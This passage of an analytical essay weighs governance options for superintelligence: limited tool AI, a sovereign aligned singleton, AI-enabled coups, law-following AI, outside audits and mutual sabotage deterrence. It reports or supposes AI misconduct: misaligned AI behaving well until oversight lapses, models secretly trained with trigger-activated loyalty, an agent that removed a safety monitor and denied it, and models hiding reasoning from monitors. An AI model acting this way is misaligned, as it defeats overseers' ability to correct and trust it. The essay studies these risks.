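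Developers could make a breakout take longer by building tools that are hard to convert. Aguirre suggests training systems that are poor at planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. He admits this may be difficult, because pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to increase the others. People would also have to keep the most powerful tools secure. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards, and Aguirre expects any AI capability that exists to spread eventually. Better algorithms would also weaken both his cap on computation and the draft treaty's.

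Good tools would reduce the temptation to cheat by making mutual restraint more valuable. In the cheating model, if the medicine, wealth and security they provided raised that value from 3 to 12, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 89 to 42 percent, unless the tools also made victory more valuable.

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by doing without AGI. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. AlphaFold is strong evidence that narrow tools can transform a field, but protein structure is a well-defined problem with plenty of data, while many other problems are poorly defined and have little data.

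Aguirre acknowledges that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive. He thinks waiting is still the better choice under uncertainty, because almost everyone would get the benefits of AGI if people built it safely later. But people who die in the meantime would miss those benefits, and an ageing population with a credible promise of longer life might vote to end the wait. Aguirre doesn't insist on a permanent limit. He would let humanity decide later, after a worldwide discussion, whether to build controllable AGI or even let machines run the world.

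The arrangement could also last without being good. Bostrom warned that an oracle that worked perfectly could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Aguirre expects even limited tools to bring personalised manipulation, better scams and widespread job losses, and he answers "a clear...maybe" on whether people can manage them. His confidence applies to tools about as powerful as the best of early 2025, and today's systems are already more powerful than that.

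Overseers would have to stay attentive for generations, and reliable tools make this harder. If one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous, an official who reviews 50 a day will see a dangerous one about every 200 working days. After months of approving sound advice, she may barely read it. Her successor may never have done the work without AI, and so may be unable to tell when the AI is wrong. An oversight body could plant known errors among real recommendations to keep officials in practice and measure how many they catch. But it could plant only errors that people know how to recognise, and a tool much cleverer than its overseers might make other kinds.

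## One aligned superintelligence in charge

Supporters of a sovereign AI want a superintelligence that pursues large goals by its own judgement, without human overseers or instructions. If it could stop every challenger, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. If its goals also matched what humanity wants, people could live under its protection without having to supervise it.

A sovereign AI could stop a secret project before it finished, whereas a ban or a limit on agents has to deter parties who could gain by cheating. Arms races would end because nobody else would have a chance of winning one. The AI could also keep people from making engineered plagues or a rival superintelligence, and the methods of permanence described earlier might let it outlast any government.

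Most of the danger would come at the start. Suppose handing power to the AI has a 30 percent chance of going wrong, but the arrangement is almost perfectly safe afterwards. An alternative with a 1 percent annual risk of collapse would be less likely than this one to last 36 years. But a sovereign AI with bad values would be just as hard to remove as one with good values, so a failed handover would be permanent.

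Stein-Perlman (2021), in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, argued that worlds with several powers are generally worse than worlds with one, though he has since marked the post as no longer endorsed. Each power can misuse superintelligence in the same ways as a single ruler. They can also fight, waste resources in competition or accidentally cause a disaster while threatening one another. His argument is strongest if one power's failure ruins the rest. If instead two powers each controlled half the world, couldn't harm each other and each had an independent 30 percent chance of wasting their half, the expected loss would be the same as under one ruler with the same odds, but the chance of losing everything would fall from 30 to 9 percent.

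### Gaining power without starting a war

The AI or its makers would first need a decisive strategic advantage. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter on how humans and AI could cooperate, warns that the prospect of one could itself cause a catastrophe. A nuclear power that expects a rival's AI to take over the world has a reason to attack first, even if nobody could build such an AI.

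Suppose a state values the present situation at 0, war at −6 and life under its rival's AI at −10. Attacking is its better option if it thinks the rival's project has more than a 60 percent chance of success. If it instead expected the AI to treat its people tolerably, and valued that outcome at −5, attacking would never be the better option. The AI's intended values could therefore affect the risk of war before anyone switched it on. But rivals would have to believe what the builders told them about those values. The major powers could avoid this problem by building the AI together, but they would then have to agree on what it should do.

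### Getting alignment right the first time

Engineers normally learn from failures, but a sovereign AI with the wrong goals might not let anyone correct it, so the first attempt may have to succeed. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* calls this the "first critical try". Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects that attempt to rely on the equivalent of sigmoids, a component most neural networks used for decades until researchers discovered and adopted a better one, the ReLU. He doesn't claim that the problem would defeat scientists who had a century and unlimited retries.

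A goal that sounds harmless could be disastrous. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of an AI trained to make people smile, which might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky wouldn't irrevocably launch an AI until it was significantly better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works properly.

Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends first building a more limited AI to carry out one fairly simple task that removes the immediate danger, and attempting a sovereign AI only afterwards. This would give people more time, but an AI able to remove the danger might already give its owners a decisive advantage, which they might prefer to keep.

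### What people would want if they knew more

Even a perfect method of alignment wouldn't settle what the AI should be aligned to. Programmers could give it their own principles, but Yudkowsky has consistently opposed this. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle, and today's principles may look equally foolish to later generations.

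Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is to have box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. The AI can see that Fred's real motive is hatred, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a calmer Fred would be horrified, so it would leave the murder out of his volition.

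The AI would make such predictions for everyone alive and act where the predictions agreed. A prediction would count for less if it was very uncertain, if the person's wishes contradicted one another, or if the person today couldn't understand the result. The strength of a wish would matter as well as the number of people who shared it, so a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 percent. Where people disagreed, the AI would leave them alone. For example, it would stop anyone from killing them for raw materials but let them choose their own food.

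Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point. If people's extrapolated volitions favoured a different system, the AI would replace itself with that system or shut down. He also hoped that people who disagreed about values could agree on the procedure, and so would have less reason to fight over who built the AI. Arbital compares people who disagree this way to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but both trust experiments to settle it.

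People may not converge, however much they reflect. In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) points out that much of today's moral agreement is about things useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want can both support hospitals. Once technology can redesign minds, the first might want to create beings in constant bliss, and the second might see almost no value in doing so.

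Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a random walk. If two people start with the same views and then change their minds at random, the expected distance between their views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. Real reflection isn't entirely random, and good arguments may bring people's views closer together. But if there are objective moral truths, most people may find them too alien to act on, and if there are none, people have little reason to reach the same views.

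The proposal allows for disagreement, since the AI acts only where people's volitions cohere. But if they rarely cohere, the AI might do nothing more than prevent a few disasters.

A majority might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky accepts that, even after extrapolation, 80 percent of people might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. Arbital describes a safeguard in which the AI also extrapolates the volitions of the people who helped build it, and lets them accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the builders reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This might prevent an atrocity, but it gives the builders a veto that nobody else has.

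The outcome also depends on details of the procedure. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions may lead to different stable end points, and would accept any that gave people a good place to live. Arbital's proposal includes everyone alive, even infants and uncontacted tribes, but leaves out animals and the dead, on the assumption that the living would choose to protect those groups' interests if that was right. A commenter replied that the procedure could just as well weight people by their present influence, or include everyone who has ever lived. Weighting everyone equally would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who might then oppose the project.

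Even a procedure that looks fair can go badly wrong. In one version, based on a proposal by Bostrom, representatives of everyone's volitions bargain over the future. If they fail to agree, one of them, picked at random, decides everything. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 percent, failing to agree is worth

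0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would be better off accepting a deal worth nothing to them, so the 1 percent could demand the whole future in return for not creating hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this observation and agrees that it rules out that version.

Predicting that Fred would eventually agree also doesn't mean he has consented. Between humans, Yudkowsky thinks Fred's refusal should settle the matter once he has heard the argument, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too eager to interfere. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. When a questioner objected that a majority could coerce individuals, he replied that a collective system could later choose to give everyone individual control, while an individual system could never switch back. He also refused to write in a bill of rights because,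 if he listed ten rights, he would expect to get at least three wrong. These are good reasons for caution about what to program, but they don't establish consent. A worldwide referendum before launch would provide some consent, though it would still override those who voted no.

### Weighing moral theories

An AI could also act under moral uncertainty, without trying to predict what people would agree on. It would assign a probability to each moral theory, score the possible futures by each one and choose the policy with the highest probability-weighted average score. It would need a way to compare theories that measure value in different units.

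MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much this can matter by assigning equal probability to three theories. One sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, one limits both, and one limits only how good it can be.

| Theory | Best feasible future | Happy, free society confined to the solar system | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Both limited | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
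| Only goodness limited | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

Suppose a cautious policy has a 90 percent chance of the solar-system society, a 5 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst future. With the scores above, the cautious policy averages about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333.

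But the theory with no limits and the theory that limits only goodness both count suffering without limit. One could argue that both should therefore give the worst future the same score, which means multiplying every score in the "No limits" row by 10,000. The cautious policy then averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. So the choice of units determines whether the AI accepts a 10 percent chance of the worst future anyone could bring about.

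Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer some methods of comparison to others, but they don't firmly conclude which is right. The programmers or the AI would have to choose a method, the list of theories and the probability of each theory. People who hold none of those theories would have to live with the result.

### A guardian that only prevents catastrophe

A guardian AI would have a narrower job. It would prevent extinction, devastating wars and the creation of a hostile superintelligence, and otherwise leave people alone.

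Yudkowsky built some of this restraint into his own proposal by requiring less agreement for the AI to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would set a few background rules, as predictable as laws of nature, and give humanity "a breathing space to grow up".

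A guardian would need less moral agreement than the other designs, since almost everyone objects to extinction. It would still need as much power as any other singleton. To stop people from making a plague in a basement, for example, it would have to be able to find out what was happening in every basement.

People would also have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. If only extinction counts, the guardian won't stop a dictator from enslaving everyone. If oppression counts too, the guardian has to judge how much is too much, and it starts to resemble a government. Yudkowsky mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and danger but care nothing for their liberty.

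Even a guardian that leaves people alone favours some moral views over others. If it lets settlers keep whatever stars they reach first, the most aggressive may end up owning most of the universe. If it forbids settlement, some environmentalists will approve, but people who value large, flourishing populations will think almost all potential value has been lost. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is often "no safe option" that most reasonable moral views would consider great. Later generations who disagreed with the guardian's choice might have no way to repeal it.

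### What a small error could cost

In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an AI with nearly the right values would probably be much worse than one with exactly the right values. A rich, free and happy society could still miss out on most of the value it could have achieved, for example by mistreating digital minds or misunderstanding what makes a life go well.

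Suppose that the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space. If the future scores 0.7 out of 1 on each, its total value is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

For the total to reach 0.9, each factor would have to score about 0.98.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define these scores using gambles. A future worth 0.17 is as good as a gamble with a 17 percent chance of the best feasible future and an 83 percent chance of extinction. Many people would choose the guaranteed future without hesitation, and both writers admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, it will on average achieve only 5 to 10 percent of what it could.

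The paper's illustration scores a future by multiplying five factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. The average future scores only 0.03, and one better than 99.9 percent of the rest scores about 0.48. This assumes that the factors are independent, but a sovereign AI would settle all five with the same judgement. If all five always had the same random value, the average score would be 1/6, or about 0.17, and the chance of a score above 0.5 would rise from under 0.1 percent to about 13 percent. This favours a single ruler, provided that an AI with good judgement about freedom also has good judgement about digital minds.

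The conclusion doesn't follow on every view of value. If overall value is the average of the factors instead of their product, a future that scores 0.7 on each scores 0.7 overall. There may also be an upper limit to value that an ordinary utopia can almost reach. For example, if a future's value is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount of good minus the amount of bad, then a future with 10 units of good and 2 of bad scores 0.9997 out of a maximum of 1, so its flaws hardly matter.

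Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to apply such a limit to good and bad separately. With the same formula, the good is then worth almost 1 and the bad takes away 0.86, so the future scores only about 0.14. They also object that subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit can make a tiny change matter far too much. If vast amounts of good and bad exactly cancelled out, adding one happy solar system could turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one.

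A limit on the value of the whole universe wouldn't make a great future easier to reach. The universe is probably so large that humanity's contribution would be tiny, so value would still rise roughly in proportion to the resources people used well. On that view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

These objections are strong against particular formulas but weaker against the view that no single scale can rank every possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill set that view aside without calling it unreasonable. Someone who holds it could still think some errors disastrous, but would have no reason to accept the figure of 0.17.

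### Preserving values through successors

A sovereign AI would probably redesign itself many times, and each new version would have to keep the values of the last. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky asks for a guarantee that would hold through "a billion sequential self-modifications". For the AI to have a 90 percent chance of keeping its values through all of them, each modification could have at most about a one in 10 billion chance of altering those values. Testing could hardly establish a risk that low, so the AI would need something closer to a mathematical proof. The guarantee would cover how the AI chooses its actions but not their effects on the outside world.

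A successful guarantee that the AI will keep its values would also preserve any mistakes in them. Coherent extrapolated volition partly addresses this, because the AI would keep looking for changes that people would want and could rewrite its own rules. But if its method of predicting what people want was wrong, it might never find the error.

### Whether humans should be able to correct it

Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the AI before launch but not redirect it. They might appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. After launch, the programmers would have no special role.

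Even that single check carries a risk. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks inspect the future their AI has planned, see that it lacks glorious deaths and are tempted to override it. If they refuse on principle to look, a programming error may turn their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky also points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, partly because of changes that were improvements.

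Allowing people to correct the AI after launch would protect them from more mistakes, but someone could use the same controls to seize power. Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of a serious flaw, and human overseers would find and fix it 80 percent of the time. Correction then raises the chance of good values from 70 to 94 percent. But if somebody has a 0.1 percent chance of capturing the controls each year, that advantage disappears after about 295 years. With a 1 percent yearly chance, it lasts only about 29 years.

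These figures support keeping the controls for a limited time. If the overseers gave them up after 50 years, with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of capture, the chance of a good outcome would be about 89 percent. This assumes that serious flaws would appear within 50 years, but a misaligned AI would have a strong incentive to behave well until the controls expired.

The overseers might also make things worse without anybody seizing power. Stein-Perlman describes how a single power controlling an aligned superintelligence could fail. Its leaders might mean well but make a poor choice permanent, or leave the decision to legislators or voters who hadn't had time to study it. A coalition might deadlock, or give each member its own copy of the AI and so revive the rivalry that a single power was supposed to end. A badly written constitution might rule out the best futures, and a discontented faction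 might take over if the safeguards were weak.

He worried more that people would choose something pleasant and stop there. He thought almost any group would accept a bargain in which nearly everyone on Earth had a wonderful life for ten billion years, but nobody could ever use resources from outside the solar system. This would be a catastrophe if a galaxy of flourishing worlds is billions of times better than one, but it might be an excellent choice if value has a low upper limit. A commenter doubted that people would settle for it, because most visions of humanity's future include expansion into space.

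The overseers could do less damage with an off switch than with controls that let them change the AI's goals. Someone who seized the switch couldn't make the AI serve them directly, but could threaten to end the protection everyone had come to depend on. Shutting down a flawed AI might also restart the race to build another.

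## A state or small group ruling through obedient AI

A superintelligence that followed instructions would avoid some of the problems of a sovereign AI, because nobody would have to work out what humanity wants before switching it on, and people could correct it when it went wrong. But it would serve whoever had the right to instruct it, and that might be one person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. Progress on alignment reduces the danger from AI but could make a human takeover easier, because an AI army would be more likely to obey a would-be dictator.

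### How a few people could take power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this limit by replacing soldiers and officials.

Suppose that a president who has lost an election orders ten commanders to occupy the capital. The plan needs all ten, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of obeying. The chance that they all obey is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. If ten copies of one AI system replace them, each with the same 70 percent chance of obeying, the copies will nearly always make the same decision, so the chance that all ten obey is close to 70 percent. The president could also have the system trained to obey him every time. If it were trained to refuse such orders, every copy would refuse, so the outcome depends heavily on who controls the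 training.

A plotter with no official command over the AI could secretly train it to be loyal to him. For example, an executive at an AI company might train a model to serve the army normally until he signaled it to help him take power. If the company used that model to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Testers might never find the signal, for the reasons given earlier about disloyal AI.

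A few people might also have sole access to the strongest models, and use them to plan a coup or break into military computers while everyone who could stop them had only weaker models. Such a gap could open quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that AI was improving as if the computation used in training grew more than 30-fold a year. At 30-fold a year, a six-month lead would be equivalent to having about 5.5 times as much training computation.

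Courts and legislatures might respond too slowly. The same paper describes a scenario in which the century of technological progress after 1925 happens in ten years and everything else speeds up to match. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In reality, human institutions wouldn't speed up as much as the technology. If a court took six months to rule on an emergency decree, the government would meanwhile gain as much new technology as it once would have in five years.

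### Where the regime would be strong and weak

Even an incompetent or unpopular dictator who took power this way would be safe from mutinies and strikes, and value lock-in might let his wishes outlive him.

Succession could replace a kind ruler with a cruel one. It could also be harder than in past dictatorships, in which a surviving elite usually kept the regime going. A ruler who governs through AI doesn't need an elite, but he would have to tell the AI whom to obey after him. An heir who knew he had been named would have a reason to kill the ruler. If the ruler named nobody, his death could start a fight over control of the AI. He might name an heir without telling even the heir, but the next ruler would then receive total power without preparation.

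A ruling group would have a different problem, because its members could expel one another. Suppose that the AI obeys a majority of a council, that each member wants the largest possible share of power, and that nobody supports a purge that might lead to their own removal. A council of three is unstable because any two members can expel the third, after which neither can outvote the other. A council of four can last. Three members could expel the fourth, but each of them knows that the remaining three would soon become two. A council of five would expel one member and stop at four. By the same reasoning, the councils safe from purges are those whose size is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). If one member of a council of eight died, four of the remaining seven would have a reason to expel the other three.

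The council could require unanimity, which would prevent purges but let any member block a decision. Stein-Perlman thought a discontented faction was more likely to seize a superintelligence when the people controlling it were scattered and had little in common. A small, close group would be safer from factions, but it would concentrate power further.

If the regime ruled only one country, it would also have to worry about foreign rivals with comparable AI, who could shelter its exiles or attack it. This would give the rulers a reason to seek control of the world, even if they had wanted only to stay in power at home.

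The rulers would also depend on AI they couldn't check. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup will probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters have to trust the AI with force and can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. The commenter accepts that if the AI takes over a country and then hands power to the plotter, this is some evidence that alignment works.

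It may not be strong evidence. Suppose that the plotter starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is loyal, and that a disloyal AI would hand over power anyway 60 percent of the time, in order to wait for a better moment. After the handover, the chance that it is loyal is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625.

The new dictator would still have more than a one in three chance of depending on an AI that meant to betray him. If it betrayed him, his regime would end, but his subjects would be no freer.

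### AI that obeys the law

AI could restore some of the protection that human refusal used to provide. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed a way to do this in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which summarises the proposal, says developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal relies on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Agency law assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their bosses want, which keeps bosses from profiting by pushing harm onto others. An AI agent without this duty would give its boss a power that no employer of humans has had.

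People who disagree about politics might still agree that AI shouldn't break the law, but laws written for humans may not be enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when humans take them but damaging at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a police officer may be free to watch a public street, but an AI that watched every street and remembered every face could help a government crush its opponents. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to a machine.

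A ruler with a compliant legislature could legalize his dictatorship, and law-following AI would then enforce it. Developers could tell the AI to put the constitution above ordinary laws, but somebody would have to decide what the constitution meant. If the AI decided, it would have the powers of a supreme court. If it deferred to human judges, the ruler could try to replace them.

The AI also has to keep refusing when the ruler tries repeatedly. If an AI refuses an unlawful order 99 percent of the time, and a ruler tries 100 independent wordings, the chance that it obeys at least once is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). An AI that reported the first attempt to a court would give the ruler far fewer chances.

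### Who can change the rules

Published rules let outsiders see which orders an AI is supposed to refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the most authority to fixed "root" rules, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, then those of developers who build products with the models, and then those of users. It forbids using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

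OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It called faithfulness the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

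The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the absolute prohibitions hadn't changed and that root rules still come only from the document itself. The new text warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, because such a model will fail in cases nobody anticipated. It also warns against a model that privately decides what people really want, which "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". If a user is about to make a mistake, the model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually want as the user's decision. The model also has to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down.

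An AI that should both refuse unlawful orders and accept correction faces a conflict when the person giving the order also controls its training. If it accepts correction, its makers can train it to stop refusing. If it resists, it might stop a president from violating the constitution, but it could also stop anyone from fixing its mistakes. OpenAI chose to have its models accept correction. Its rules therefore offer more protection against a customer who wants to rig an election than against the company's own leaders or a government that took control of the company, either of whom could rewrite the rules.

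Even so, having to retrain the AI could slow a coup and expose it. The new document asks the model to flag evidence that someone has compromised its oversight, and people who work on the training might also raise the alarm. If retraining took 20 engineers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of alerting outsiders, the chance of a leak would be 88 percent. If AI did most of the work and only three engineers were needed, the chance would fall to 27 percent. Automating AI research would therefore weaken a check on power inside the company, much as automating the army would weaken one in the state.

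Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document. A week before the update, it said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. One difficult case would be a president who postpones an election during a real epidemic while judges disagree about whether he may.

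### Shared access and outside auditors

Another safeguard is to share access to powerful AI among the branches of government. A legislature and courts with models as good as the president's would be more likely to notice a plot, and military AI could require approval from more than one branch before acting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

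By late 2026 the strongest models were less widely available than this would require. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. One of these, a research version of Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

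The companies had good reason to hold these models back, since the sources said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. But a company that keeps its strongest AI to itself also gives its leaders the sole access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, had rejected a future in which control of AI is "concentrated in the hands of a few". Releasing a dangerous model would spread control more widely, but it would also give more people access to a dangerous system.

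Outside auditors could examine such models without making them public. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this included the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

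METR had substantial access, but it used the pilot to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. An audit meant to prevent coups would also have to check whether a model was too obedient to one person. A model secretly loyal to a chief executive might follow ordinary company instructions perfectly, so auditors would need to know who could change its training and what the company's leaders had asked it to do. Chains of thought may also become less useful as evidence. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them.

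### Whether a democracy's lead would be safer

Some people would accept these risks to keep a dictatorship from building superintelligence first. They argue that a ban could miss a hidden project and a balance of power could end in war. A democratic state with a large lead could take time to test its systems, then use its power under the control of voters, courts and a free press. The American Enterprise Institute has objected that a ban by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage, which supports part of this case.

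In his 2021 post, which he no longer endorses, Stein-Perlman argued that whether Google, the United States or North Korea built superintelligence made little difference to the chance of a nearly perfect future, because none of them wanted what was best. People living under the winner would still care a great deal whether it was a democracy or a police state.

The case for a democratic lead depends on the winner staying democratic. Let s be the chance that a democracy gains the lead without causing a war, and p the chance that it then stays democratic. Suppose that lasting democratic control is worth 1, war and permanent dictatorship are worth 0, and the best alternative, such as a ban or a balance, is worth b. Seeking dominance is better only if

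s × p > b.

If s is 0.8 and b is 0.5, p has to be above 0.625. Assuming that a democracy will remain one means setting p at 1. But elections and courts restrain a government partly because soldiers and officials might refuse to help it defy a ruling or an election result, and a government with obedient superintelligence wouldn't need their help.

Every election would also put a new leader in charge of the AI. If each election has a 2 percent chance of choosing somebody who uses the AI to stay in power for good, democracy has about a 50 percent chance of surviving 34 elections, or 136 years with an election every four years. Countries have often returned to democracy after a dictatorship, but a dictator who controlled the world's only superintelligence might never have to give up power. The safeguards above could lower the risk at each election, but they would have to keep working for as long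 as the arrangement lasted.

Most of the world also couldn't vote in those elections. About 4 percent of people live in the United States, and everyone else would be ruled by a foreign power they couldn't remove. It might treat them generously, but their welfare would depend on American voters' choices.

A coalition of democracies would reduce some of these dangers. If several countries held essential parts of the chip supply and no government could run the strongest AI alone, a leader who seized power in one of them could lose access to it. More people would also have a vote. But the coalition might act more slowly than a single state. Its rivals would still have reason to fear it unless they could bargain for a share of power before anyone knew who would win. The coalition would also protect less well against a seizure of power if computing became so cheap that one member could run the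 strongest AI alone.

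## Rival powers that deter one another

Several states or blocs might each have superintelligence, or be able to build it, without any of them ruling the rest. Each would deter the others by threatening to attack. A tyrant in one country would still face rivals abroad, unlike the ruler of a world government. But the arrangement lasts only as long as every power expects a bid for supremacy to fail.

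In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe the best-known version, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to build superintelligence alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes, so it has little reason to try.

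### How the threat of sabotage works

Rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the project's builders kept control of the AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it might give the builders technology that could be used to disarm a nuclear power, such as sensors that reveal every submarine. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the most likely route to such an advantage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

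States would begin by spying on a project. They might then sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider corrupt the training data. If that failed, they could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the builder another chance to stop.

The threat deters only if rivals can see a project and damage it. Both sides also need a rough idea of what would provoke an attack, and the builder must believe its rivals would carry one out. Large data centres are easy to see from space, and none above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

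Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect these conditions to last on their own. They want rivals to reach understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. They would also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody would bomb one that was only running consumer services.

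### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and argues that MAIM lacks or may lack them. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) replies to critics of MAIM.

| Nuclear deterrence | Objection to MAIM | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|---|
| A missile launch is a clear red line | AI improves gradually | Fully automated AI research is a red line, and vague threats can also deter |
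| Each side can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden, and their power is hard to judge | The largest projects need huge data centres, and inspections can reveal more |
| Each side knows who attacked | A cyberattack may be anonymous | Sabotage works even if nobody knows who did it |
| Weapons survive a first strike | AI might destroy the ability to respond | Rivals act before the project succeeds, not afterwards |
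| Retaliation almost always works | Builders may repair the damage | Delay and extra costs are useful too |
| Warheads can't launch themselves | AI might escape control | This gives even a builder's allies a reason to worry |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think this way yet | MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

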